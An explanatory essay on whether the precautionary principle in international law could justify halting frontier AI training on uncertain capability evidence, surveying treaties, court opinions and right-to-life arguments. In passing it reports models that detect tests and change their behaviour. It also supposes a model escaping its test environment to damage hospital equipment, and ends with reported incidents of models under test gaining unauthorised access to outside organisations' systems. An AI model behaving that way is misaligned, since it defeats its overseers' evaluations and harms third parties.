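# The precautionary principle in international law as grounds for halting AI training on uncertain evidence

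## What the precautionary principle says and what a halt to AI training would involve

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. It comes from environmental law and was motivated by a series of cases in which regulators waited for proof of danger and got it too late. Asbestos is a common example, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Treaties on climate change, marine pollution and the ozone layer now contain versions of the principle. Lawyers have recently asked whether it also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it does, and that states therefore have a duty under international law to regulate AI development to guard against the risk of human extinction.

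A training halt is a binding order or agreement to stop, or not to start, training runs of a defined kind, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. It leaves governments much less room than a duty to regulate does. Suppose a company is two months into a three-month training run for its next model. Tests on a partly trained version suggest, but do not show, that the finished model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Some experts who see the results are alarmed, and others think the test is a bad one. The government of the country hosting the data centre, and other governments whose citizens would share the harm, must decide whether to stop the run now or let it finish and then reassess.

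Some AI developers have already taken precautions on uncertain evidence, though milder ones than a halt. The second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. According to a passage that Machine Herald (2026) quotes, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

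### Training, release and what testers can see

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. Training is the computation that adjusts them. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next piece of data, and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error, known as the loss. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. Frontier AI training is the training of the most capable general-purpose models.

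Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it. The developer may offer the model as a paid service, publish its weights for anyone to download, or keep it for internal use. Someone can therefore steal the model, or staff can use it, before the public knows it exists. Rules on release come too late to address those dangers, which is the main reason for proposals to restrict training.

Capability evidence means test results, incidents and expert judgement about what a model can do or will soon be able to do. This evidence is hard to get before a training run because there is no model to test, so forecasters work from the planned amounts of computation and data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns against treating these inputs as capability. Researchers can predict a planned model's overall loss quite well, but individual abilities are much harder to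 predict because some appear in sudden jumps that break the extrapolation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The same survey describes a partial remedy from 2024. Extra training on a specific task brings out an ability in weaker models than would otherwise show it. By training small models this way, researchers could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method gives useful warning, but not of abilities that emerge only after a larger increase.

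Once a training run is under way, testers can examine saved copies of the unfinished model. But an ability may appear abruptly even while the loss falls smoothly, so not finding it in week six is weak evidence that the model will still lack it in week ten. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a system that predicts when an ability will appear, with a margin of error. The system gave no false alarms on 18 training runs that the researchers had deliberately blocked from acquiring the ability. This is encouraging, but with only 18 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. A government that stopped runs because of such alarms would want a tighter figure.

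Even a finished model is hard to measure. Its score depends on how many attempts, how much computation and which tools the testers allow, so a test with fixed limits can understate what the model can do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, also stop being useful faster than anyone replaces them, because models reach the top score or the questions leak into training data, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The most direct evidence on weapons would come from experiments on how much a model helps people with a harmful task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that large studies of this kind can take months, while new models arrive week to week. It proposes using existing studies of older models to estimate, from a new model's benchmark scores, how much harmful help it would give. Some models can also now tell a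 test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the Safety Report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, while too small a test budget, or a model that behaves differently under test, makes it look less capable. Because the evidence may be wrong in either direction, a government deciding what to do cannot simply correct for a known bias.

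A halt would physically stop only the computation. The developer could save the current weights and resume later, though the delay might cost money and weaken its competitive position. Models already trained would keep working, and weights already published would stay in circulation. The effect of a halt would also depend heavily on how the banned activity was defined. The Safety Report, in a passage reproduced in *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. A halt that covered only the initial run would therefore miss a growing share of progress, while one that covered every later refinement would restrict a lot of ordinary software work. Existing treaty drafts define the banned activity in different ways. No government has had to apply such a definition in practice. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause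 but, as Druzin and colleagues remark, there was no pause.

### From the North Sea to Rio

Most commentators trace the principle to West Germany in the 1970s and its *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of taking care in advance". The Danish Environmental Protection Agency quotes a 1976 German text stating that environmental policy must protect natural resources and ensure they are used with care, in addition to warding off imminent hazards and repairing damage.

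Germany then took the idea to the international conferences on the North Sea. At the first, in 1984, the participants agreed that coastal states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects", though *The Precautionary Principle in the International Arena* notes that they did not yet use the word "precaution". The 1987 conference did use it, and its declaration, reprinted in the Parliament of Australia's *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999), accepted action against the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. The ministers had in mind substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living tissue, so they already knew a good deal about the hazard but lacked proof of the particular damage. With a half-trained AI model, the nature of the hazard is also unknown.

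The best-known version of the principle comes from the 1992 UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, writes that developing countries rejected a long, treaty-style "Earth Charter", and that negotiators agreed on a final text only when Tommy Koh, who chaired the preparatory talks, forced a compromise. According to the Third World Network, negotiators on toxic chemicals had already accepted precaution, and alarm over the climate and the ozone layer pushed reluctant states to accept it too. A European attempt to call precaution a "principle" failed, and the Rio Declaration uses "approach" instead. Some countries still prefer that word because it carries less legal weight, as IISD (2020), an environmental policy institute, explains.

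### Principle 15, phrase by phrase

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) sets out the precautionary approach with many qualifications. States are to apply it widely to protect the environment, "according to their capabilities". Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as their reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

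The drafters did not specify how probable or plausible "threats" must be, so later treaties and courts have had to supply a standard. The half-trained model would lead to harm only if the finished model had the ability to cause it, someone got access to the model, and that person used that ability.

The damage must be "serious or irreversible", so either is enough, and a biological attack could plainly be both. Irreversibility is perhaps the best argument in the text for acting during training rather than afterwards, because a developer can delete a model, but nobody can recall its weights once copies are on the open internet.

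Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, and from ignorance, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. A half-trained model presents uncertainty and some ignorance, since it may turn out to do things that nobody thought to test. Principle 15 seems wide enough to cover both, because it refers to a lack of "full" scientific certainty. But it only rules out scientific doubt as a reason for delay, and a government may instead delay because a halt would cost too much or because it expects rivals to carry on.

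The term "cost-effective" was a late addition. The Bergen Declaration of 1990 has almost the same sentence as Principle 15 but without the term. The 1992 climate convention includes it and explains it as securing global benefits at the lowest possible cost. On that reading, governments should use cost to choose between measures that give the same protection. If tighter data-centre security or a delayed release would protect people as well as a halt, a government following Principle 15 should choose whichever costs least.

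The "capabilities" in Principle 15 are those of states, not AI models. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted this phrase as allowing for differences between states with different means. Under that interpretation, the few countries with large data centres and skilled testers would have to do the most about AI.

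The phrase "environmental degradation" is the part of the Rio wording that fits AI worst. The chamber read the second sentence as covering only measures to prevent such degradation, but a biological or computer attack harms people first. The 1992 conventions on the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic also list hazards to human health, so the restriction comes from the Rio wording rather than from precaution itself.

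### Permission, duty and burden of proof

The legal force of any such text depends on its form. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body entitled to ask it. It carries authority but, unlike a judgment, binds no one. The Rio Declaration is a conference declaration and formally non-binding, and it is disputed whether its Principle 15 has since become customary law. States can still give the principle legal force by writing it into other rules. The regulations on exploring for minerals in the international seabed refer to Principle 15, and the ITLOS chamber held, in an opinion that was itself advisory, that they turn a "non-binding statement" into an obligation.

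Precautionary texts also differ in what they require. Principle 15 is usually read as permitting precautionary action rather than requiring it. On that reading, a government could cite it to defend stopping the training run without proof of harm, but a government that let the run finish for a reason other than lack of proof would not violate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading on which Principle 15 is only a rule about arguments, which excludes a bad reason for inaction and leaves the choice of action open.

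The OSPAR convention on the north-east Atlantic goes further and requires its parties to take preventive measures once there are "reasonable grounds for concern", even without conclusive evidence of cause and effect. OSPAR's *Precautionary Principle* adds that the OSPAR commission has extended the rule from pollution to all human activities. Under a similar duty for AI, a government that saw the worrying test results and did nothing would be in breach. It would not necessarily have to order a halt, because "preventive measures" could also mean better security or a ban on release.

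A third kind of text moves the burden of proof to whoever wants to proceed. The *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution, says the proponents of a risky activity should demonstrate that its benefits outweigh the potential damage. If they do not fully understand the possible harm, the activity "should not proceed". The London Protocol of 1996, which covers dumping waste at sea, is a binding example. Earlier rules listed what ships could not dump. The Protocol bans all dumping except of possibly acceptable wastes on a "reverse list", according to IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*.

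This version would support a training halt most strongly, since no run could start until its developer had justified it. How many runs it would stop depends on the standard of proof. Under the Charter's wording, hardly any frontier run could go ahead, because nobody fully understands beforehand what the model will be able to do. Defenders of burden-shifting usually ask only that the proponent show safety to a set threshold, and they point out that this gives companies a reason to gather evidence they might otherwise avoid. A developer might then have to produce forecasts from smaller models, a testing schedule and conditions for stopping. States would have to write such a rule themselves, though. Governments have argued in disputes with one another that precaution shifts the burden of proof on its own, but *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* reports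 that none had succeeded by the time it was written.

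## Whether the principle binds states that have not agreed to it

Precaution can bind a state that has joined no precautionary treaty only if it has become custom, which requires both general practice and acceptance as law. International courts have had several chances since 1997 to decide whether precaution meets this test, and none has clearly held that it does. In more recent rulings, courts have treated precaution as part of a duty that already binds every state, which makes the question less important.

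### Two rivers and the seabed

The first of these cases arose from a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work and later abandoned much of it, citing fears for Budapest's drinking water and for wetlands upstream. Before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, Hungary pleaded necessity, a defence that excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it does so to avert a grave and imminent peril.

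In its 1997 judgment the Court accepted that a state may invoke necessity to protect its environment, and that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough to arrive. But it held that serious uncertainty about the dams' effects could not by itself establish a peril, so Hungary had broken the treaty. Hungary had also invoked the precautionary principle by name. The judges noted that both governments agreed on the need for precautionary measures, but did not rule on the principle's status. Under this reasoning, if stopping a training run meant breaking a treaty, perhaps one protecting foreign investors, and necessity were the government's only defence, worrying but inconclusive test results would probably not be enough.

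Thirteen years later, in the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. It argued that the 1975 treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay therefore had to show that the mill it had allowed to open would not cause significant damage. The Court held that precaution "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof, and that the party asserting a fact must establish it. The Court added that the other side should co-operate by providing evidence it holds. Argentina failed to prove that the mill was polluting the river unlawfully. A state complaining about a training run abroad would find it even harder to prove its case, because the developer and the host government would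 hold nearly all the capability evidence.

Argentina did win on procedure, and that part of the judgment recognised something like a temporary halt. The treaty required each state to notify the other of planned works and to negotiate over objections. The ICJ held that Uruguay could neither build nor authorise the mills during this process, since otherwise the negotiations would have no purpose. But the treaty gave the two sides 180 days to agree, and once the talks had failed Uruguay could build "at its own risk" without waiting for a judgment. The Court had already refused in 2006 to order an interim suspension of construction, and in 2010 it refused to have the mill dismantled for procedural breaches alone. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give other governments a delay of some months and a right to be heard, but no veto. The temporary halt came entirely from the treaty, so without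 such a clause a government could not count on even that much.

The 2011 opinion of the ITLOS seabed chamber went further on custom. The chamber noted that a growing number of treaties and other instruments contained the precautionary approach, many in the words of Principle 15. It found that this had started a "trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", but not that the approach was already custom. It treated the ICJ's remark about interpretation in *Pulp Mills* as support for the trend. A commentary published by the American Society of International Law suggested that the finding of a trend was perhaps the most significant thing the chamber said about precaution.

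In its other finding, which has proved more useful, the chamber held that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence for states that sponsor seabed mining, even where no mining regulation mentions it. Due diligence is a state's duty to make its best efforts to stop activities under its control from causing serious harm elsewhere. A sponsoring state fails in this duty if it disregards plausible signs of risk because the science is incomplete.

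### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

A group of small island states then asked the full tribunal what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires of states on climate change. The convention dates from 1982 and does not mention precaution, but ITLOS (2024) held that parties to the convention must apply the precautionary approach when regulating marine pollution from greenhouse gases. It reasoned that precaution is implicit in the convention's definition of pollution, which includes potential harm. On custom, the tribunal repeated the 2011 statement about a trend without saying whether the trend had progressed since.

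In July 2025 the ICJ gave its own advisory opinion on climate change, at the request of the UN General Assembly. It held that the duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to co-operate in protecting it are customary law, and that the "polluter pays" principle is not part of the applicable law. It classed precaution as one of several "guiding principles for the interpretation and application" of other rules. The wording looks deliberate, because the Court described the duty to co-operate as both custom and a guide to interpreting other rules, but described precaution only as a guide. UNRIC's *Climate*, published by the UN's regional information centre, states that the principle "applies in full", which is stronger than what the Court held.

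However, the ICJ also applied the seabed chamber's reasoning about due diligence to the customary duty to prevent harm. The Court said that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty, and that precaution, "where applicable", guides them in working out what the duty requires. The chamber was addressing states that sponsor seabed mining in its 2011 opinion, whereas the duty to prevent harm binds every state. The legal scholar Caroline Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, welcomes the ICJ's opinion as valuable guidance on how precaution informs custom as well as treaties. That seems right, and it is compatible with the Court's silence on whether precaution is itself a customary rule.

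Climate change is an odd test of precaution, though, because little of the basic science is in doubt. The ICJ called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", and partly for this reason it held states to a stringent standard of diligence. There is no comparable scientific consensus on AI. A court could apply the ICJ's reasoning on uncertainty to AI and still require less of governments, although the ICJ also held that the standard of diligence rises with the seriousness of the possible harm.

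The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued the boldest of the three opinions, at the request of Chile and Colombia. According to the court's official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), states must act with "enhanced due diligence", which includes thorough risk assessment, ambitious prevention, continuous monitoring and supervision of companies. The court also declared that causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment violates a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule from which no state may depart even by treaty. The Verfassungsblog commentary *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (2026) counts this among the "structural shifts" the opinion brought about in environmental law.

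The Inter-American Court's peremptory norm forbids causing irreversible environmental damage, whereas precaution concerns what to do when nobody knows whether damage will follow, so the court's opinion is not a ruling that precaution is custom. CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), by a human rights organisation that supported the two states' request for the opinion, explains that the norm applies where a state "knows, or ought to know" from available science that its actions will cause emissions or environmental harm with potentially irreversible consequences. A host government that honestly could not tell what a partly trained model would do might fall outside it. The norm's legal basis can also be challenged. The court derived it largely from the argument that other rights would be meaningless on an uninhabitable planet, but the Vienna Convention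 on the Law of Treaties defines peremptory norms by their acceptance among states as a whole. The ICJ declared no such norm in its own opinion, given three weeks after the Inter-American one was published.

Precaution itself has a smaller role in the summary, but the duty based on it is closer to a halt. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that, because of the precautionary principle, states must not authorise any climate adaptation strategy that could damage ecosystems until an impact assessment has shown it to be viable. This duty to withhold permission while evidence is missing applies to only one class of projects.

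### The dispute over customary status

Several prominent lawyers think the courts have been too timid. Philippe Sands, who was one of Argentina's counsel in *Pulp Mills*, argues in his environmental law textbook that there is enough state practice to make a good case for customary status. The Dutch scholar Arie Trouwborst reviewed treaties, declarations and national practice in a 2002 book and concluded that precaution had become customary law. He also argued that it gives states a right to act on reasonable grounds for concern and, where the harm may be serious or irreversible, a duty to do so.

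The Brazilian judge Antônio Cançado Trindade voted with the majority in *Pulp Mills*, but in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* he regretted that his colleagues had not affirmed the precautionary principle. In his view, fundamental principles are the "substratum" of the legal order, so judges can recognise them without first surveying what states do. That would make it much easier to hold every state to precaution. It would also let judges bind states to a principle whose content those states never settled, which is a large part of the opponents' objection.

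The United States has long been the main opponent of treating the principle as binding custom. In the dispute over hormone-treated beef at the World Trade Organization (WTO), it argued that precaution is an "approach" rather than a rule of customary law, and the WTO's appeal judges declined to decide the point. The American international lawyer Daniel Bodansky has argued that versions of the principle differ too much to be one rule. Some permit action and others require it, and they set different thresholds of harm and evidence. *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* likewise reports that the principle's precise meaning remains uncertain even though its importance is widely acknowledged. The uncertainty matters legally because the ICJ held in 1969 that a treaty provision can become custom only if it could form the basis of a general rule. Bodansky has also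 argued that much supposed environmental custom reflects what governments say to one another more than what they do.

The objection about differing versions is very strong against the demanding forms of the principle, because no one could plausibly claim that states generally ban activities until their proponents prove them safe. It is weaker against the idea that nearly all the versions share, that scientific uncertainty alone does not justify inaction. A court could declare that idea to be custom without deciding anything else. The shared idea has the best claim to bind all states, but it also requires the least of them, so it helps advocates of a halt less than the demanding forms would.

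Even if the principle became custom, the United States might not be bound by it. A state that clearly and consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming is generally exempt, unless the rule is a peremptory norm. The American insistence on the term "approach" rather than "principle" would be the obvious evidence of such an objection. It would be of little help against the duty to prevent harm, because the United States itself relied on that duty in the case that first established it.

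### From an excuse for acting to a duty to act

*Trail Smelter* was an arbitration over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged property in Washington State. As the ICJ recalled in 2025, the arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, where "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Under that rule, a government could wait for proof. Later courts made prevention a continuing duty that arises once there is a risk of significant harm, before any harm has occurred. Once precaution is part of the diligence this duty requires, a government can breach the duty by ignoring an unproven risk.

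Principle 15 rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delaying precautions, but it does not address a government's other reasons for delay. The duty of due diligence fills much of this gap. If the duty covers AI, a government that lets a half-finished training run continue because it fears falling behind a rival must still have done what was reasonable about the risk.

The ICJ said this requires a state to have laws, procedures and enforcement that reach private companies as well as public bodies. As far as its means allow, the state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. It must also carry out risk assessments, and notify and consult other states as appropriate. In the example, the government would have to obtain the alarming test results from the developer, probably commission its own tests, and consider whether the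 weights were secure enough while those tests ran.

None of this amounts to a duty to halt. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes adequate efforts complies even if harm occurs, and it normally has some choice of means. In 2011 the ITLOS chamber said that sponsoring states must take measures that are "reasonably appropriate" within their legal systems. ITLOS was more explicit in 2024, when it held that the duty to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution "does not entail the immediate cessation" of pollution from greenhouse gases, even though it regarded the risk as high and the possible damage as irreversible.

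That last holding does not apply neatly to AI. The tribunal noted that past emissions would go on damaging the sea even if new ones stopped, and it read the duty as requiring states to reduce existing pollution and eventually prevent it. A training run is a single activity at known sites, and stopping it before the model acquires a dangerous ability might prevent the harm altogether. States are also limited in their choice of means, because ITLOS held that which measures are necessary is an objective question, not a matter of each state's preference. If better security, restricted access and further testing would all plainly fail to contain a grave risk, stopping the run could be the only diligent course. That is an inference from the general rule, however, and no international court has yet ordered a comparable halt on that basis. In the ordinary case, a host government could answer a complaint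 by pointing to the lesser measures it had taken, and the complaining state would have to show why they were inadequate.

The duty to co-operate does not require states to halt training either. It could oblige governments to share information and negotiate seriously about dangerous training, but the ICJ repeated in *Pulp Mills* that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach agreement.

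### What the United States and China have joined

The United States and China host most frontier training, so it matters which precautionary texts each has accepted. Both endorsed the Rio Declaration, but their record on the main treaties is mixed.

| Treaty | Where precaution appears | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Preambles | Party | Party |
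| Climate convention (1992) | Article 3 | Party, but the president ordered withdrawal in January 2026 | Party |
| Biodiversity convention (1992) | Preamble | Signed, not ratified | Party |
| UN fish stocks agreement (1995) | Article 6 | Party | Signed, not ratified |
| London Protocol on dumping at sea (1996) | Article 3 | Signed, not ratified | Party |
| Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms (2000) | Articles 10 and 11 | Not a party | Party |
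| Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants (2001) | Article 1 | Signed, not ratified | Party |
| Central Arctic fishing agreement (2018) | Article 2 | Party | Party |

Withdrawal from the climate convention takes effect at least a year after formal notice, so the United States is still a party in December 2026. China has also joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the tribunal interpreted in its 2011 and 2024 opinions. The United States has not joined, so that treaty does not bind it.

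Each of these treaties covers a particular subject, and none mentions AI. China's promise to be cautious about modified organisms creates no obligation concerning its data centres. Treaty membership is more useful as evidence about customary law, since it shows that both governments accept precaution in some fields. The United States' failure to join some treaties is weak evidence that it rejects precaution as such, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a president may sign one that the Senate never approves.

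For now, the customary duty to prevent harm is the most promising basis for holding both countries to precaution without their specific agreement. It would be hard to enforce, because neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Another state could bring a case against either country there only if that country consented or a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction over the dispute.

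## Whether training an AI model is a harmful activity that precautionary law can reach

The customary duty to prevent harm binds both the United States and China, but the courts that linked precaution to it were dealing with seabed mining and greenhouse gases. Principle 15 concerns "environmental degradation", and in 2025 the ICJ described the customary duty as a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Training a model is a computation inside one country that, apart from its electricity use, injures nobody. Most of the harms people fear would come later, when someone used the model, stole it or lost control of it. A government that wanted another country to stop a training run on precautionary grounds would therefore have to show that the law covers this kind of activity.

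### Harm through physical consequences

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) define harm more broadly. The Commission is a group of legal experts set up by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law. Its articles cover harm to "persons, property or the environment", so deaths from an engineered disease would count even if no ecosystem suffered. The countries involved need not share a border. The articles also cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people who worry about frontier AI would describe the risk. The Commission chose not to list hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date.

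The difficulty is that the harm must arise through the activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to exclude harm from monetary and socio-economic policy. It explained that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger of an accident at the depot, which comes from the weapons' explosive properties, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in war, because storing them does not entail that use.

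Model weights are also a kind of stockpile. If the half-trained model in the earlier example finishes training and a customer, or a thief who has copied the weights, uses it to make a biological weapon, the harm depends on someone else's decision, as it does when an army fires stored weapons. The articles probably do not apply in that case. If the model instead gets out of its test environment and disables hospital equipment abroad, the harm is more like an explosion at the depot. The articles therefore fit loss of control better than misuse, even though experts probably disagree more about the danger of loss of control.

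Even an escape might fail the test, because software does damage through information rather than fumes or an explosion. A lawyer could reply that the Commission meant to exclude only economic and social policy, and that a computer attack that stops a ventilator has a physical result in the ordinary sense. This reading seems reasonable, but it would be new.

Uncertainty about the risk is less of an obstacle. A state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but the Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, even if the people running the activity underestimated it. States must also keep checking for activities that carry such a risk, because an activity can become hazardous after it starts. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. Similarly, a training run that looked harmless at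 first could come under the articles if later tests gave alarming results.

If the articles did apply, the host government would have to authorise the activity in advance, on the basis of a risk assessment, and authorise any major change to it. If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm abroad, the government would have to notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. A country that had received no notice could demand one if it had documented grounds amounting to more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". During the consultations that followed, it could ask the host to suspend the activity "for a reasonable period", and the host would have to do so where appropriate.

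That is in effect a short training halt. The other countries have no veto, and if consultations fail, the host country may go ahead as long as it takes their interests into account. The Commission also lists the activity's economic viability among the factors to weigh, and comments that prevention should not cost so much that the activity is no longer viable. A developer would cite that comment against an open-ended halt.

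The articles are not themselves binding. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to an introduction published by the United Nations. The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them when the UN last updated it in 2015. Some of the articles restate duties that the ICJ has since recognised as customary law, such as notification and consultation. A government relying on the suspension clause would have to show that this clause is also customary law, but the comparable pause in *Pulp Mills* came from a treaty.

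### From the environment to AI

Druzin and colleagues make a different argument that avoids the physical test. They start by claiming that precaution now extends beyond environmental law. Treaties on hazardous chemicals and modified organisms use it partly to protect human health, a WTO agreement allows temporary health measures on incomplete evidence, and the EU's courts have extended it to health and consumer safety. They add that environmental law has always been concerned with people. The Stockholm Declaration of 1972 refers to the "man-made" environment as well as the natural one, and the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns.

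These examples show that precaution can protect people. They are weaker evidence that it applies to technology in general, because chemicals and modified organisms are physical things that spread through air, water and food. States also wrote a separate clause into each treaty. These clauses may be evidence of a general idea, or a sign that states thought precaution applied only where they had put it in writing.

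Druzin and colleagues then claim that precaution is a general principle of international law. General principles are a source of law alongside treaties and custom, and courts mostly use them to fill gaps. *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* also calls precaution "a new general principle of international law", and describes its rise from obscurity within a decade as meteoric. But some of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite support only a general principle of international *environmental* law, and their conclusion omits the word "environmental".

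Trouwborst, who argues that the principle is customary law, wrote in 2007 that in general international law "the reach of the precautionary principle is restricted to the environment", as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Because he supports the principle, his view is hard to dismiss as hostility to it. The WTO's appeal judges were similarly cautious in 1998, observing that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

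State practice may have changed since then. The ICJ's 2025 opinion does not settle the matter, because the General Assembly asked only about the climate. For now, Trouwborst's position seems stronger. On his view, precaution as a free-standing rule would apply to a training run only if the expected harm passed through the environment. The release of an engineered pathogen might just qualify, but an attack on a bank's computers would not.

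Druzin and colleagues note that even the weaker, permissive reading of precaution could help a government defend itself against claims under trade and investment law. A government that stopped a training run at home might use this defense, but it would not help a government that wanted to stop a run abroad.

### The right to life

The final step in the argument is the strongest, partly because it depends less on the earlier steps than Druzin and colleagues suggest. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone from arbitrary deprivation of life. This right directly binds only states, not private developers, but states must also protect people from threats that others create. If that duty already covers uncertain threats, it matters little whether precaution is also a general principle.

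There is decent authority that a state's duty to protect life can apply before anyone is harmed. General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, asks states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities, such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, before any particular person is in immediate danger. The content of the duty is also promising for anyone who wants controls on training, because the European Court says the rules must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity.

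The same sources give less guidance on how much uncertainty the duty can accommodate. General Comment 36 endorses a "precautionary approach", but in a passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The Inter-American Court also endorsed one in 2017, when discussing serious and irreversible damage to the environment. Trouwborst's restriction therefore applies here as well, at least to the texts that name precaution. In the waste-site case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, an expert report had warned officials about methane roughly two years before an explosion killed people living nearby. The officials were ignoring a known hazard, so the case did not involve disagreement about whether a hazard existed.

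The Committee's climate cases support the same conclusion. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, to show that a threat need not be imminent. But the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could say it also has time to act against human extinction from AI, but it would have more trouble saying so about the half-trained model, where specific tests have suggested a specific danger within weeks. The right-to-life argument thus works better for the half-trained model than for the extinction risk that Druzin and colleagues wrote about.

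A duty to regulate is also much weaker than a duty to halt, and Druzin and colleagues expressly leave open what form the regulation should take. A government that licensed large training runs, inspected the developer's security and required tests at set intervals could argue strongly that it had complied. A licensing system would still let the government stop a particular run by refusing or withdrawing its licence.

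The article comes closest to supporting a halt when it discusses AI that states develop themselves. Such systems must not take life arbitrarily. Druzin and colleagues argue that if nobody can design them to respect that limit, states must ask whether the programmes are compatible with the right to life at all. But most frontier training is private, so this stricter reasoning does not apply to it directly.

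Enforcement across borders is another weak point. Druzin and colleagues see human rights law as useful because it already has tribunals that can hear complaints, and they rely on the Inter-American Court's view that states are responsible for damage abroad caused by activities on their territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to extend its jurisdiction this way in a climate case that young people in Portugal brought against 32 other countries. The United States has ratified the Covenant but not the protocol that allows individual complaints, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. No international court can hear an individual's right-to-life complaint against either country.

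### Training and release as separate legal objects

Even if precautionary law covers AI, it may cover only a model's release, not its training. Product laws usually apply when a company offers something to the public, because that is when other people are exposed to it and an inspector has a finished product to examine. The EU's AI Act follows this pattern by banning certain systems from being sold, put into service or used. The Council of Europe's AI convention similarly asks its parties to consider a moratorium or ban on certain "uses" of AI.

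Druzin and colleagues mostly do the same. On the burden of proof, they argue that developers should have to understand the threat from their products "before placing them on the market". Under that rule, a company could still train any model it liked if it kept the model in-house. They also quote the view that some risks can be dealt with only at the design stage, which suggests an earlier check, but they do not specify what it would be.

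A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, treated training and release separately. Developers would have needed a way to shut a covered model down completely before they could start training it, and they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm before releasing it. The bill indicates that legislators can regulate training as a separate activity. Precautionary law does not draw this distinction, because nobody drafted it with software in mind.

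### The testing incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 showed that a model can do damage before its release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January.

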